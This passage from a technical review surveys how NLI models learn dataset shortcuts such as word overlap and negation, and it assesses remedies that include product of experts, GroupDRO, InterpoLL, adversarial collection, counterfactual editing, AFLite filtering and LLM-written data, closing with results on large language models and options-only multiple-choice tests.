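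The weak model must not be too accurate. When Sanh and colleagues used a weak model with 41 million parameters in a product of experts, the main model scored 97% on HANS's non-entailed pairs, but 3% on the entailed pairs and 28% on MNLI. The weak model already classified most of the ordinary examples correctly, so the main model learned mainly from the examples that the weak model got wrong.

A weak model also cannot distinguish a shortcut from an easy but legitimate inference. If it correctly predicts that a man playing a guitar is playing an instrument, training will give that example less weight too. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their methods effectively shrink the training set in this way, and write that a model would ideally have to solve the easy examples by some other means.

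Utama and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy on ordinary test data by gradually weakening the biased model's influence during training, which they call annealing. With a product of experts, annealing raised MNLI accuracy from 80.7% to 81.9% but lowered HANS accuracy from 68.5% to 66.8%. On the Quora questions, reducing that influence to zero brought back the model's original behaviour, so a model can still pick up a shortcut at the end of training.

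### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), which Sagawa and colleagues developed, changes the goal of training. The developer divides the examples into groups, for instance by label and word overlap, and training minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over models: max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and increases it when that group's loss is high.

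The cautious overlap rule described earlier had an average loss of 0.34 nats, but its loss on the exceptions alone was 2.23. GroupDRO would train the model to reduce the larger loss. A model unable to tell the exceptions from the supporting pairs would then do best by giving entailment a probability of 50%, which makes the loss ln 2, or 0.69, in both groups. To get below 0.69 in both, the model has to learn what distinguishes the two groups. In a comparison by Korakakis and colleagues, GroupDRO raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 72.5%, while its MNLI accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.3%.

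The main drawback of GroupDRO is that someone has to define the groups. It also cannot separate two shortcuts if the exceptions to both are in the same group as ordinary examples.

### Blending typical and untypical examples

InterpoLated Learning (InterpoLL), Korakakis and colleagues' blending method, needs no predefined groups. It trains in the following steps:

1. A small model is trained on the data. Examples it labels correctly count as typical and the rest as untypical.
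2. For each typical example, the algorithm picks a random untypical example with the same label.
3. It draws a number λ between 0 and 0.5 and blends the main model's internal representations of the two: (1 − λ) × typical + λ × untypical.
4. The main model learns to predict their shared label from the blend. Untypical examples stay as they are.

For example, the algorithm might blend two entailed pairs, one whose sentences share many words and one whose sentences share few. Word overlap then becomes a weaker sign of entailment, but typical examples keep their full weight. This may be why MNLI accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.6% while HANS accuracy rose.

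The method also helped larger models. HANS accuracy rose from 73.8% to 78.2% for the larger BERT and from 78.9% to 84.5% for a version of T5 with three billion parameters. However, the untypical group is crude. Sanh and colleagues' small model got a third of MNLI wrong, so a similar model would pick out far more pairs than the few hundred exceptions to the overlap rule, including some that are wrongly labelled.

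### Searching for shortcuts by program

A weak model's errors show which examples are unusual but not why. UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's system for testing patterns by rewording sentences, also searches for patterns automatically. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, such as a negative word in the hypothesis. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false. The system runs the code on 5,000 examples and keeps the patterns that have a statistically significant link to a label in two separate parts of the sample.

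On MNLI, the search found versions of word overlap, negation and hypothesis length. The language model's training data probably included published work on MNLI's artifacts, which weakens the evidence that the search discovered these patterns independently.

After the rewording test, UNMASK uses each confirmed pattern to form six groups of equal size, one for each label with and without the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava tried several training methods with these groups. A product of experts with extra weight for rare combinations of pattern and label worked best on HANS, raising accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% for BERT and from 74.5% to 78.6% for RoBERTa. BERT's accuracy on MNLI's matched set fell by no more than 1.2 points.

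Another method erases the patterns from BERT's internal representation, but this lowered BERT's MNLI score by about 15 points. The drop fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that a model needs information about shared words to do the task.

UNMASK also helped on a collection of online comments used for abuse detection. The researchers divided the comments by whether they were abusive and which demographic group they mentioned, then measured accuracy on the category where the model did worst. Retraining only BERT's last layer on balanced groups from UNMASK raised this accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with groups labelled by hand. The same retraining gave no benefit on NLI, so the method that works best on one dataset may not help on another.

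The search can find only patterns that fit in a line of code, so it would probably miss a shortcut based on topic or writing style.

### Whether the gains on HANS carry over

The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent before and after each change to its training. Starting scores differ because each group trained its own models, and HANS scores can vary by several points between runs.

| Method | Study | MNLI | HANS |
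|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting, overlap model | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 → 83.5 | 62.4 → 69.2 |
| Product of experts, overlap model | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 → 83.0 | 62.4 → 67.9 |
| Product of experts, 2,000-example model | Utama and colleagues | 84.5 → 80.7 | 61.5 → 68.5 |
| Product of experts, small model | Sanh and colleagues | 84.5 → 81.4 | 62.4 → 68.8 |
| GroupDRO | Korakakis and colleagues | 84.9 → 84.3 | 62.4 → 72.5 |
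| InterpoLL | Korakakis and colleagues | 84.9 → 84.6 | 62.4 → 75.6 |

Some loss on MNLI is to be expected, because its test pairs contain the same clues as the training pairs. A more serious objection is that a method may just replace one bias with another. Sanh and colleagues' figures for the two halves of HANS give some support to this:

| Training method | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
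|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| Product of experts, small model | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| The same, with some ordinary training loss added | 94.5% | 41.4% |
| Product of experts, overlap model (Clark and colleagues) | 64.7% | 71.2% |

All three changes made BERT better at rejecting false entailments and worse at recognising true ones. Overall accuracy rose by about six points but, as with retraining on HANS-like pairs, some of the gain may come from predicting entailment less often.

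He and colleagues found that a gain on HANS may not extend even to another test of the same shortcut. Their most successful version on HANS, which used a biased model built around word overlap and negation, raised BERT's F1 score for non-entailment from 8 to 71 on the lexical overlap pairs. But it lowered the F1 score for entailment from 19 to 15 on the MNLI pairs with *and true is true* added. The researchers suspect that the added words also confuse models in other ways.

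Results on ordinary data from other sources are also modest. Utama and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with a method that discourages overconfidence on examples the biased model finds easy, then tested it on four other NLI datasets. Targeting word overlap raised accuracy on two datasets by 1.2 and 1.4 points and lowered it on the other two by about half a point. Using the 2,000-example model, which captures several shortcuts, improved accuracy on all four by an average of 1.1 points, compared with 6.2 points on HANS.

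Similarly, in Korakakis and colleagues' comparison, Sanh and colleagues' method added 9.4 points on HANS but only 0.2 on average across MNLI's mismatched set, SNLI and SICK. On a set of MNLI pairs altered to expose several weaknesses, GroupDRO added 0.2 points and the product of experts lost one. InterpoLL gained more, adding 3.6 points on the altered pairs and 2.8 on the three ordinary datasets, although its own developers reported these results. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, the method that added more than 12 points on HANS left BERT's accuracy on SNLI at 80%.

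## Can better collection, editing or filtering remove the clues?

The training methods above leave the dataset unchanged and are meant to stop a model from using the clues in it. Researchers have also tried changing the data, by collecting examples differently, editing finished ones, or deleting those that give the answer away.

### Writing against a model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked Mechanical Turk workers to write hypotheses that a trained model would get wrong for *Adversarial NLI*. Each worker received a short passage and a label, wrote a hypothesis to match, and saw the probability the model assigned to each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other workers checked the hypotheses the model got wrong, and the writer earned a bonus if they confirmed the label. A worker gains nothing by writing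 *nobody* for a contradiction, because a model that has learned that clue will answer correctly.

The model in the first round was a BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI. The second and third rounds used RoBERTa models also trained on the examples from earlier rounds. The resulting dataset, Adversarial NLI (ANLI), has 162,865 training examples and 3,200 test examples. The test set contains only verified examples that the model got wrong, but the training set also includes ones it got right.

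The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on the test sets from the three rounds. Guessing would score about 33%.

| Training data | Input | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | hypothesis only | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% |
| SNLI, MNLI, a fact-checking dataset and ANLI | hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| the same four datasets | both sentences | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

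ANLI's workers also left clues in their hypotheses, since a hypothesis-only model with ANLI in its training data scored 9 to 16 points above chance. Nie and colleagues write that hypothesis-only models perform poorly on ANLI, which is true of the one trained on SNLI and MNLI. That is unsurprising, because ANLI's examples were chosen for fooling models trained on those datasets. Some of ANLI's clues were probably the same as MNLI's, since a model trained only on ANLI's hypotheses scored 51.9% on MNLI's. Others may have come from workers' personal habits. Three models trained on all the data scored three to five points lower on test examples by workers who had written none of the training data, though Nie and colleagues consider this difference negligible.

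Adding ANLI to the other three datasets hardly changed RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI or MNLI. The stress tests are sets of altered MNLI pairs that each target one weakness. On these, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6% for numerical reasoning and from 81.6% to 85.9% for antonyms, but stayed at about 62% for negation and 67% for word overlap. The paper reports that ANLI helped on all four, but for negation and word overlap the improvement is only over a much older model.

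The model improved where workers had found an easy way to fool it. Numbers and quantities featured in 38% of the examples that the researchers analysed from the first round and 32% of those from the second. Nothing in the procedure steered workers towards word overlap.

### Linguists who watch the data arrive

In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) had experts guide the crowdworkers. The researchers divided about a hundred Mechanical Turk workers into three groups, and each group wrote 3,500 NLI examples a week for five weeks. One group followed MNLI's procedure. For the other two, five linguists examined each week's examples for clues and changed the instructions for the next week. One of these two groups could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

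The linguists used pointwise mutual information to choose which words to ban under each label. By the fifth week, contradictions could not contain *any*, *never*, *no*, *nothing*, *not*, *only*, *always* or *all*. Workers could also earn 5 to 10 cents for an optional challenge, such as writing a hypothesis that shared no nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs with the premise.

These measures weakened the clues. The accuracy of models given only the hypothesis rose in every group as the training data grew, but it rose less in the groups with linguists. A classifier given only the share of overlapping words beat always guessing the most common label by 9.5 points on the ordinary group's data, and by 8.1 and 6.9 points on the data from the other two. Models trained on the linguists' data also did better on HANS pairs with misleading word overlap, but the difference was statistically significant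 only for models first trained on MNLI.

Models trained on the three groups' data had about the same accuracy on MNLI's mismatched set and on ANLI. The mismatched set contains the usual clues, so a model that has not learned them is at a disadvantage there, but this cannot explain the result on ANLI. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, with 15,000 training examples per group, all based on articles from *Slate*. Workers also attempted the optional challenges less than a third of the time. Counting the linguists' time at $40 an hour, their involvement raised the price of an example by 31%, or 59% with the chatroom. The chatroom had no measurable effect on the data.

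### Rewriting finished examples

An editor can make the same words appear under a different label instead of preventing clues. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to change a text just enough to make another label correct, and called the results counterfactually revised data. In a film review, a worker might change *one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie* to *one of the wildest ever scenes* and raise the star rating.

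For SNLI, workers rewrote each hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels, and separately did the same with the premise. This turned about 1,700 training pairs into 8,300, with five versions of each. The original hypothesis appears in three of the five, once with each label, so a model cannot predict the label from that hypothesis alone.

A hypothesis-only classifier scored 60.2% on ordinary SNLI hypotheses after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, but 44.0% after training on these 8,300 pairs instead. On the hypotheses that workers had rewritten, the same change in training data lowered its score only from 46.6% to 43.2%. Each rewritten hypothesis appears just once, so nothing cancels out the clues its writer left. For BERT, which received both sentences, the change raised the score from 44.6% to 64.6% on pairs with a rewritten premise but lowered it from 77.8% to 73.5% on ordinary pairs.

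Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether adding rewritten examples to the training data helps a model on another dataset. They trained RoBERTa on 1,700 original SNLI pairs, on those pairs plus their rewritten versions (8,300 in total), or on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and tested it on MNLI. Adding the rewritten pairs gave better results than using the originals alone, but no better than using the same number of ordinary pairs.

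One likely reason is that the rewritten dataset was less varied. Editors kept most of each sentence, so it contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary dataset. If editing a sentence takes as long as writing a new one, editing produces less new text for the same money.

When *and false is not true* was added to the hypotheses of MNLI pairs, RoBERTa scored lower after training with the rewritten data than after training on only the 1,700 originals. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. Kaushik and colleagues' editing records support this. Like the original writers, the editors used negation to create contradictions, and *no* is among the ten words they most often inserted when they turned an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction.

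### How often an edit should change the label

Gardner and colleagues worked out mathematically when edits remove a link between a word and a label. In a simple case, a dataset has two labels, and a share q of the examples with a particular word are positive. An editor changes something else in each example and leaves the word in place. The edit changes the label with probability s, which they call the edit sensitivity. Among the edited examples with the word, the share of positive ones is then:

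q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s

The table shows the result for a word that starts at 80% positive. The last column assumes that the dataset keeps each original along with its edited version.

| Edit sensitivity | Positive, edited examples only | Positive, originals and edited examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (label never changes) | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 65% |
| 1 (label always changes) | 20% | 50% |

Always changing the label therefore reverses the clue in the edited examples instead of removing it.

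An edit can also add the word to an example that lacked it. Let e be the share of edited examples with the word that acquired it in this way, and let r again be the rejection probability in Gardner and colleagues' model of a biased writer. The share of positive examples after editing is:

[1 − r(s − es + e/2)] / (2 − r)

Setting this equal to one half and simplifying gives:

r(1 − e)(1 − 2s) = 0

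This leads directly to their Proposition 1, that the edited data is unbiased only if r = 0, e = 1 or s = ½. If r = 0, there was no bias to remove. Achieving e = 1 for every word would mean inserting each word into all the examples that lacked it, which makes no sense for language. The only practical option is s = ½, where editors aim to change the label half the time.

The proof assumes that words occur independently and that the chance of changing the label does not depend on which words are edited. Real edits constantly break the second assumption, since replacing *great* with *awful* usually changes a review's label and correcting an actor's name does not. Gardner and colleagues accept that human editors cannot meet these conditions. They offer the result as a guideline and advise dataset builders to keep testing for biased words as they collect edits.

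They compared the proposition with the contrast-set edits that experts had made to two datasets. For BoolQ's yes/no questions, the median edit sensitivity of a word was 0.43. Many words in the original questions were linked to an answer, but almost none were after editing. For the IMDb film reviews, the median was 1.00, and the edited reviews showed as much bias as the originals. Both results fit the proposition, but they are limited evidence for it because the two datasets differ in many other ways.

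Rewriting reviews may still be useful despite the IMDb result, because the proposition is about edited examples on their own. For a dataset that keeps the originals, changing the label every time is the right policy, as the last column of the table shows. Kaushik and colleagues kept the originals. Simple classifiers trained on either half of their data treated *romantic* as a sign of a good review and *horror* as a sign of a bad one, but training on both halves together removed these links.

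### Deleting predictable examples

Filtering doesn't require new examples to be written, but it can create the opposite clue, as the earlier example of *no* showed. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses contain the word, of which 900 are contradictions, 50 are neutral and 50 are entailed. Deleting all 900 contradictions would mean that a hypothesis containing *no* is never a contradiction, while deleting only 850 would leave 50 hypotheses for each label and remove the clue.

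Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggested balancing clues across labels rather than trying to eliminate them. They also warned that easy examples contain inferences a model needs to learn, such as that a dog is an animal.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied an algorithm called AFLite, which deletes examples gradually:

1. Train RoBERTa on a random tenth of the data, set that tenth aside, and use the model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers.
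2. Split the remaining examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one part and use it to predict the labels of the other.
3. Score each example by the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, then return to step 2. Stop when few examples score above a chosen threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

The algorithm trains new classifiers after every deletion, so it may catch clues that the deletion has just created. If *no* came to rule out contradiction, the next classifiers could learn this, and examples with *no* would become candidates for deletion. The repetition seems to matter, since RoBERTa scored 72.1% on a version of SNLI filtered in a single pass with one model, and 62.6% on a version of the same size filtered repeatedly.

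That smaller version kept 92,000 of the 550,000 training pairs. Hypothesis-only accuracy fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. But agreement between individual human annotators and the final label also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so the algorithm had deleted many pairs that were simply clear and kept many ambiguous ones. That ambiguity must explain some of the 30-point drop in RoBERTa's accuracy from its original 92.6%.

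A milder filter left 182,000 pairs. The table shows how RoBERTa did on HANS's non-entailed pairs after training on these pairs, on a random sample of the same size, or on all of SNLI.

| Training data | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| all of SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| random 182,000 pairs | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| filtered 182,000 pairs | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

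The filtered data did best in every column, with a third of the examples. But Le Bras and colleagues do not give scores for HANS's entailed pairs, so part of the gain could come from models rejecting entailment more often.

*Dataset Cartography* (2020) chooses examples by how a model's predictions change during training. An example is easy to learn if the model gives the correct label a high probability throughout, and hard to learn if that probability stays low. Hard examples are often mislabelled. Examples for which the probability fluctuates are ambiguous and are the most useful for good performance, but some easy examples are also necessary for training to succeed.

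Gardner and colleagues applied their test for biased words to SNLI's ambiguous examples and found far fewer biased words than in a random sample of the same size. The method for selecting these examples doesn't look for particular words, but it probably picks out many exceptions to shortcuts, because models learn exceptions slowly and their predictions on them fluctuate in the meantime.

Wu and colleagues filtered computer-generated examples as they added them to a dataset. Before each batch, their algorithm runs the z-test on all the examples accepted so far. It then rejects new examples that contain a feature already biased towards their label. If *sleeping* has become a sign of contradiction, the algorithm rejects further contradictions with that word but can still accept an entailment. When the process starts from SNLI, the added examples help offset SNLI's biases. This method produced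 the gain of 2.5 points on SNLI's hard items mentioned earlier.

### Language models as writers and editors

Unfiltered text from language models can contain stronger clues than text from crowd workers, so projects that use it add checks. For *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write sentence pairs and people judge them. They started from the most ambiguous quarter of MNLI's training pairs, as measured by dataset cartography. For each, they found four pairs with the same label that a trained model represented similarly, and these tended to require the same kind of reasoning. GPT-3 then wrote new pairs on the same pattern. For example, a pair about a 5% chance of having no defects and a 95% chance of having one led to *1 percent of the seats were vacant* and *99 percent of the seats were occupied*.

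Liu and colleagues kept the half of GPT-3's new pairs on which an MNLI model's predictions had varied most between stages of its training. Two crowd workers then labelled each pair without being told the intended label, and could correct the wording. The workers revised only 3.5% of the final 107,885 pairs. Liu and colleagues kept revisions light because more rewriting could have brought back the workers' habits. The negation clue probably comes mainly from asking workers to invent false sentences, which this procedure avoids. Liu and colleagues report fewer of the known spurious correlations than in MNLI.

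Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, automated the editing as well. The method ranks two-word phrases in SNLI by their pointwise mutual information with a label, multiplied by the logarithm of how often the phrase and label occur together. One of the top phrases is *nobody is*, which appears 1,784 times, always in contradictions. GPT-5 mini rewrote only the premises of 14,631 pairs that contained such phrases, so that a different label became correct. GPT-5 mini and a second language model then checked each result, and only pairs that both approved went into the dataset.

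Román Jaimes then further trained a small model that had already been trained on SNLI, using either the rewritten pairs and their originals alone or an equal mixture of these and ordinary SNLI pairs. He drew a new random sample of ordinary pairs for each pass through the data. The last column shows how often the model labelled both the original and the rewritten version correctly.

| Further training | SNLI | Original and rewritten pairs | Both versions correct |
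|---|---|---|---|
| none | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| rewritten pairs and their originals | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| the same, mixed with ordinary pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary pairs prevented most of the loss on SNLI without lowering the other scores. But the 936 test pairs came from the same process as the new training data, and the study includes no other dataset. The rewriting also never changes a label to neutral, so *nobody is* now occurs half the time in contradictions and half in entailments, and a model can still use the phrase as a clue to rule out neutral.

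### Which remedies helped on data they were not designed for

The clearest gains came from rewriting film reviews and from *WANLI*. Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of model on 3,400 film reviews, either all original or half rewritten, and tested them on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. Models trained on the half-rewritten set were more accurate in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon, from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp and from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter.

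The same technique may have failed on NLI because SNLI's clues still help to predict the labels in MNLI, whereas a word like *horror* is little help in judging reviews of kitchen appliances, so a model gains by ignoring it. The variety of the edits may also matter. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model in *NeuroCounterfactuals* to make looser edits to reviews, which changed more of the wording. These edits improved accuracy on reviews from other sources, in some settings by more than the hand-made edits did.

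RoBERTa trained on WANLI did better than RoBERTa trained on MNLI on all eight out-of-domain test sets, which included material converted from question answering and fact-checking, even though MNLI is about four times as large. The gains included 11% on HANS and 9% on ANLI. The ANLI comparison puts MNLI at some disadvantage, because models trained partly on MNLI had misclassified all of ANLI's test examples. Liu and colleagues also weakened the clues and made the examples harder and more varied at the same time, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the improvement.

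AFLite's results beyond HANS were mixed. After further training on each round of ANLI, a model first trained on filtered SNLI beat one first trained on all of SNLI by 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points. On a diagnostic set written by experts, training on the filtered data raised accuracy by one or two points in three categories, but in one of these, which tests knowledge of the world, training on a random sample of SNLI raised it more. In the fourth category, which tests who did what to whom, accuracy fell by 2.7 points. HANS tests much the same skill, so this fall is a further reason to suspect that some of the gain on HANS came from rejecting entailment more often.

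## Do large language models still take these shortcuts?

Most of the models described so far were trained on the dataset whose shortcuts they used. People now usually give a large language model its task in a written prompt, sometimes with a few solved examples, without training it further. Ten examples are too few to teach the model that *sleeping* goes with contradiction, but it may have already learned such clues if its general training text included the dataset. Developers still fine-tune large models on collections of examples, and those models can learn shortcuts as BERT did.

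### Prompted models on the NLI datasets

Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested six models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families on SNLI, MNLI, HANS and the third round of ANLI. The largest had 405 billion parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million. All six were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The prompt listed the labels as lettered options, and the letter with the highest probability counted as the model's answer.

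Without solved examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on all four datasets. A single example helped a lot, and the improvement levelled off at about ten examples. The best models then reached 80% to 90% on some of the datasets. None exceeded 70% on ANLI, but RoBERTa had scored only 44.4% on the test set from the same round.

Models scored much higher on HANS than on ANLI, but the study reports only an overall score for HANS. Half of the HANS pairs are entailments, so a model that scores 80% overall could be right on every entailed pair and on only 60% of the others.

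The models might also have seen the test items during training. To check this, Madaan and colleagues trained two models so that they could search the training text. They marked a test item as contaminated if enough of it appeared there in unbroken runs of eight tokens, which are words or parts of words. The models scored almost the same on the whole test set as on the clean items alone. HANS had hardly any contaminated items, while SNLI and MNLI had many, probably because their premises come from public sources. Nearly every ANLI item overlapped somewhat with the training text, which left too few clean items for a reliable comparison.

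This check is weak evidence about the six models in the main experiment, which may have been trained on different text. It also covers only test items, so it would not detect a model that had learned the crowd workers' habits from SNLI's training pairs.

Madaan and colleagues read 40 MNLI items that the largest Llama model got wrong, and found some ambiguity in all of them. One premise is *you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit*, and its hypothesis is *Annexing Cuba is a great idea*. MNLI labels the pair a contradiction, but the model labelled it neutral, as did 31 of the 100 annotators who saw it for another dataset, ChaosNLI.

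ChaosNLI has 100 human labels for each of about 3,000 items, half from SNLI and half from MNLI, which are harder than average. The majority label differs from the original one for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. Using the majority labels instead raised the largest model's accuracy from 64.6% to 67.3% on SNLI and from 64.0% to 69.7% on MNLI. Its accuracy fell as people disagreed more. Many of its remaining errors therefore seem to come from uncertain labels, although a model could also fall back on a shortcut when an item is ambiguous.

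These models date from 2024. A brief search in December 2026 found no published scores for the leading commercial models on SNLI, MNLI, HANS or ANLI. Developers had largely stopped reporting them. Madaan and colleagues found that GPT-3 was the only major large language model whose release paper included an NLI score, which was for part of ANLI.

The closest recent result covers smaller commercial models and Hebrew text. In *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite matched the dataset's labels on 79.9% of 315 pairs and GPT-5.4 mini on 73.7%, compared with 82.9% and 89.1% for two human annotators. GPT-5.4 mini matched 95.2% of the entailment labels but only 45.7% of the contradiction labels. Some of the labels may be doubtful, because they came from an automatic process and one of the two annotators matched only 63.2% of the contradiction labels.

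Small open models vary more. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) tested several of them on 42,000 artificial prompts about negation, without solved examples. Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 did the task reliably, while Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 gave nearly every prompt the same label. These failures may not be due to a shortcut. The prompt may not have been clear enough for Llama 3.1, which also did poorly on ordinary NLI in Madaan and colleagues' tests until the prompt included an example.

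### Fine-tuning on a thousand examples

In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models on 1,000 MNLI pairs. They merged neutral and contradiction into one label, so their MNLI scores cannot be compared with earlier models' three-label scores.

| Model | Training | MNLI matched | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
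|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | ordinary | 92.0% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | with their remedy | 91.5% | 98.7% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | ordinary | 92.8% | 99.2% | 45.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | with their remedy | 92.9% | 99.0% | 50.3% |

BERT showed a more extreme version of the same pattern in 2019, averaging 12% on the non-entailed pairs. The small training set probably explains part of the new result. Exceptions to the overlap rule are so rare in MNLI that a random thousand pairs would contain fewer than one on average. RoBERTa-large, which is older and much smaller than LLaMA and Qwen, scored 77.1% on HANS as a whole after training on all of MNLI. LLaMA scored 69.6% and Qwen 72.2% after training on a thousand pairs. Gao and colleagues do not give HANS scores for the two models before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether they learned the overlap rule from the thousand pairs or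 already followed it.

The remedy uses each training example in three versions. One is the plain example. Another begins with an instruction to use the full meaning of both sentences, and the third with an instruction to answer "entailment" whenever most of the words match. Training lowers this quantity:

loss on the plain version + λ × (loss with the good instruction − 0.1 × loss with the bad instruction)

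Because of the minus sign, training slightly favours a model that is worse at predicting the correct label after the bad instruction. These instructions are not used at test time. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose by 8.3 points for one model and 5.2 for the other. Accuracy on entailed pairs fell little, whereas several methods tried on BERT reduced it more. Both models still got about half of the non-entailed pairs wrong.

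The same study shows the underlying problem with a simple arithmetic task. In each of 200 training examples, the answer was both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2; for example, 13 and 17 gave 15. When the two rules disagreed on new examples, LLaMA followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%. More examples of the same kind would not have helped, because they would fit both rules equally well.

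Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA on 200 medical cases, half of which included an early suggestion of the diagnosis that was right 70% of the time. LLaMA then diagnosed 65.8% of test cases correctly when they contained no suggestion, but only 37.0% when a misleading suggestion was added to the same cases. The remedy raised accuracy with misleading suggestions to 45.2%. LLaMA may already have deferred to such suggestions to some extent before the fine-tuning.

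A larger training set does not guarantee that a model's skill carries over to other datasets. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) describes a model with 0.8 billion parameters that did no better than chance on SNLI before fine-tuning and scored 89.7% afterwards. It still did no better than chance on ANLI's three rounds, scoring 28.5%, 33.0% and 32.8%. ANLI is difficult, and the model may also have lacked useful information because it received graphs of the sentences' claims instead of the sentences themselves.

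### Sentence structure as a clue to the subject

The experiment with planted correlations in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* involved a different kind of clue, the grammatical pattern of the prompt. The researchers took facts that link two names, such as Paris and France, and gave each kind of fact its own sequence of parts of speech. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on about 21,600 such examples and then varied the prompts. In the third column below, they had replaced important words with their opposites, much as in *Where is Paris undefined?*

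| Parameters | Usual pattern | Usual pattern, opposite words | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 40% |

Reversing the meaning made almost no difference, while changing the pattern roughly halved accuracy. The largest model was as vulnerable as the smallest.

The researchers looked for the same effect in existing models, using prompts from FlanV2, a collection of training instructions. For each task, they separated the wordings that led a model to answer correctly from those that didn't, replaced some words with synonyms, and tested the model again. On judging the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with the first group and 48% with the second, and GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. On E-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations, OLMo-2-7B scored 61% and 46%, and GPT-4o scored 44%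 and 21%. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy hardly differed between the groups on either task.

This design would produce some gap even without a spurious correlation, because models tend to do better on near-copies of prompts they have already answered correctly. The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative, since they could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. The experiment with planted patterns is much stronger evidence, but it shows only what fine-tuning can do.

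### Answering from the options alone

Developers may have lost interest in NLI scores, but they still report results on multiple-choice tests. On these tests, the counterpart of a hypothesis-only classifier is a model given the answer options without the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They trained it on each benchmark's training set, or on half of the test set if there was no training set, and tested it on items not used in training.

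| Benchmark | What it covers | Options only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | how everyday scenes continue | 87% | 25% |
| GoldenSwag | a corrected part of HellaSwag | 93% | 25% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | common misconceptions | 83% | 50% |
| MMMU-Pro | questions about images | 51% | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro | a harder version of MMLU | 41% | 10% |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 39% | 25% |
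| SuperGPQA | graduate-level questions | 34% | 10% |

GoldenSwag was an attempt to repair HellaSwag. Given only the answer options, prompted models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the fine-tuned model did better. Evidently, a repair can remove clues that prompted models use and still leave many that a model can learn through fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning also teaches a model to use clues that an ordinary model may not use. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when it saw the answer options without the questions. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model that sees the whole item need not rely on these clues, as is also true of the clues in SNLI.

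### Superficial clues or inferred questions

Models given only the answer options can also succeed by inferring the missing question, as Balepur and colleagues found on a school science test. Similarly, on MMLU, the inferred question matched the original 77% of the time when the answer was right and 13% when it was wrong. Step-by-step reasoning improved options-only accuracy in just 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and models were more likely to be wrong when they showed signs of a superficial strategy.

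Superficial strategies did sometimes work. One question asked what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because the other options were all things found in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer got the answer right from the options alone.

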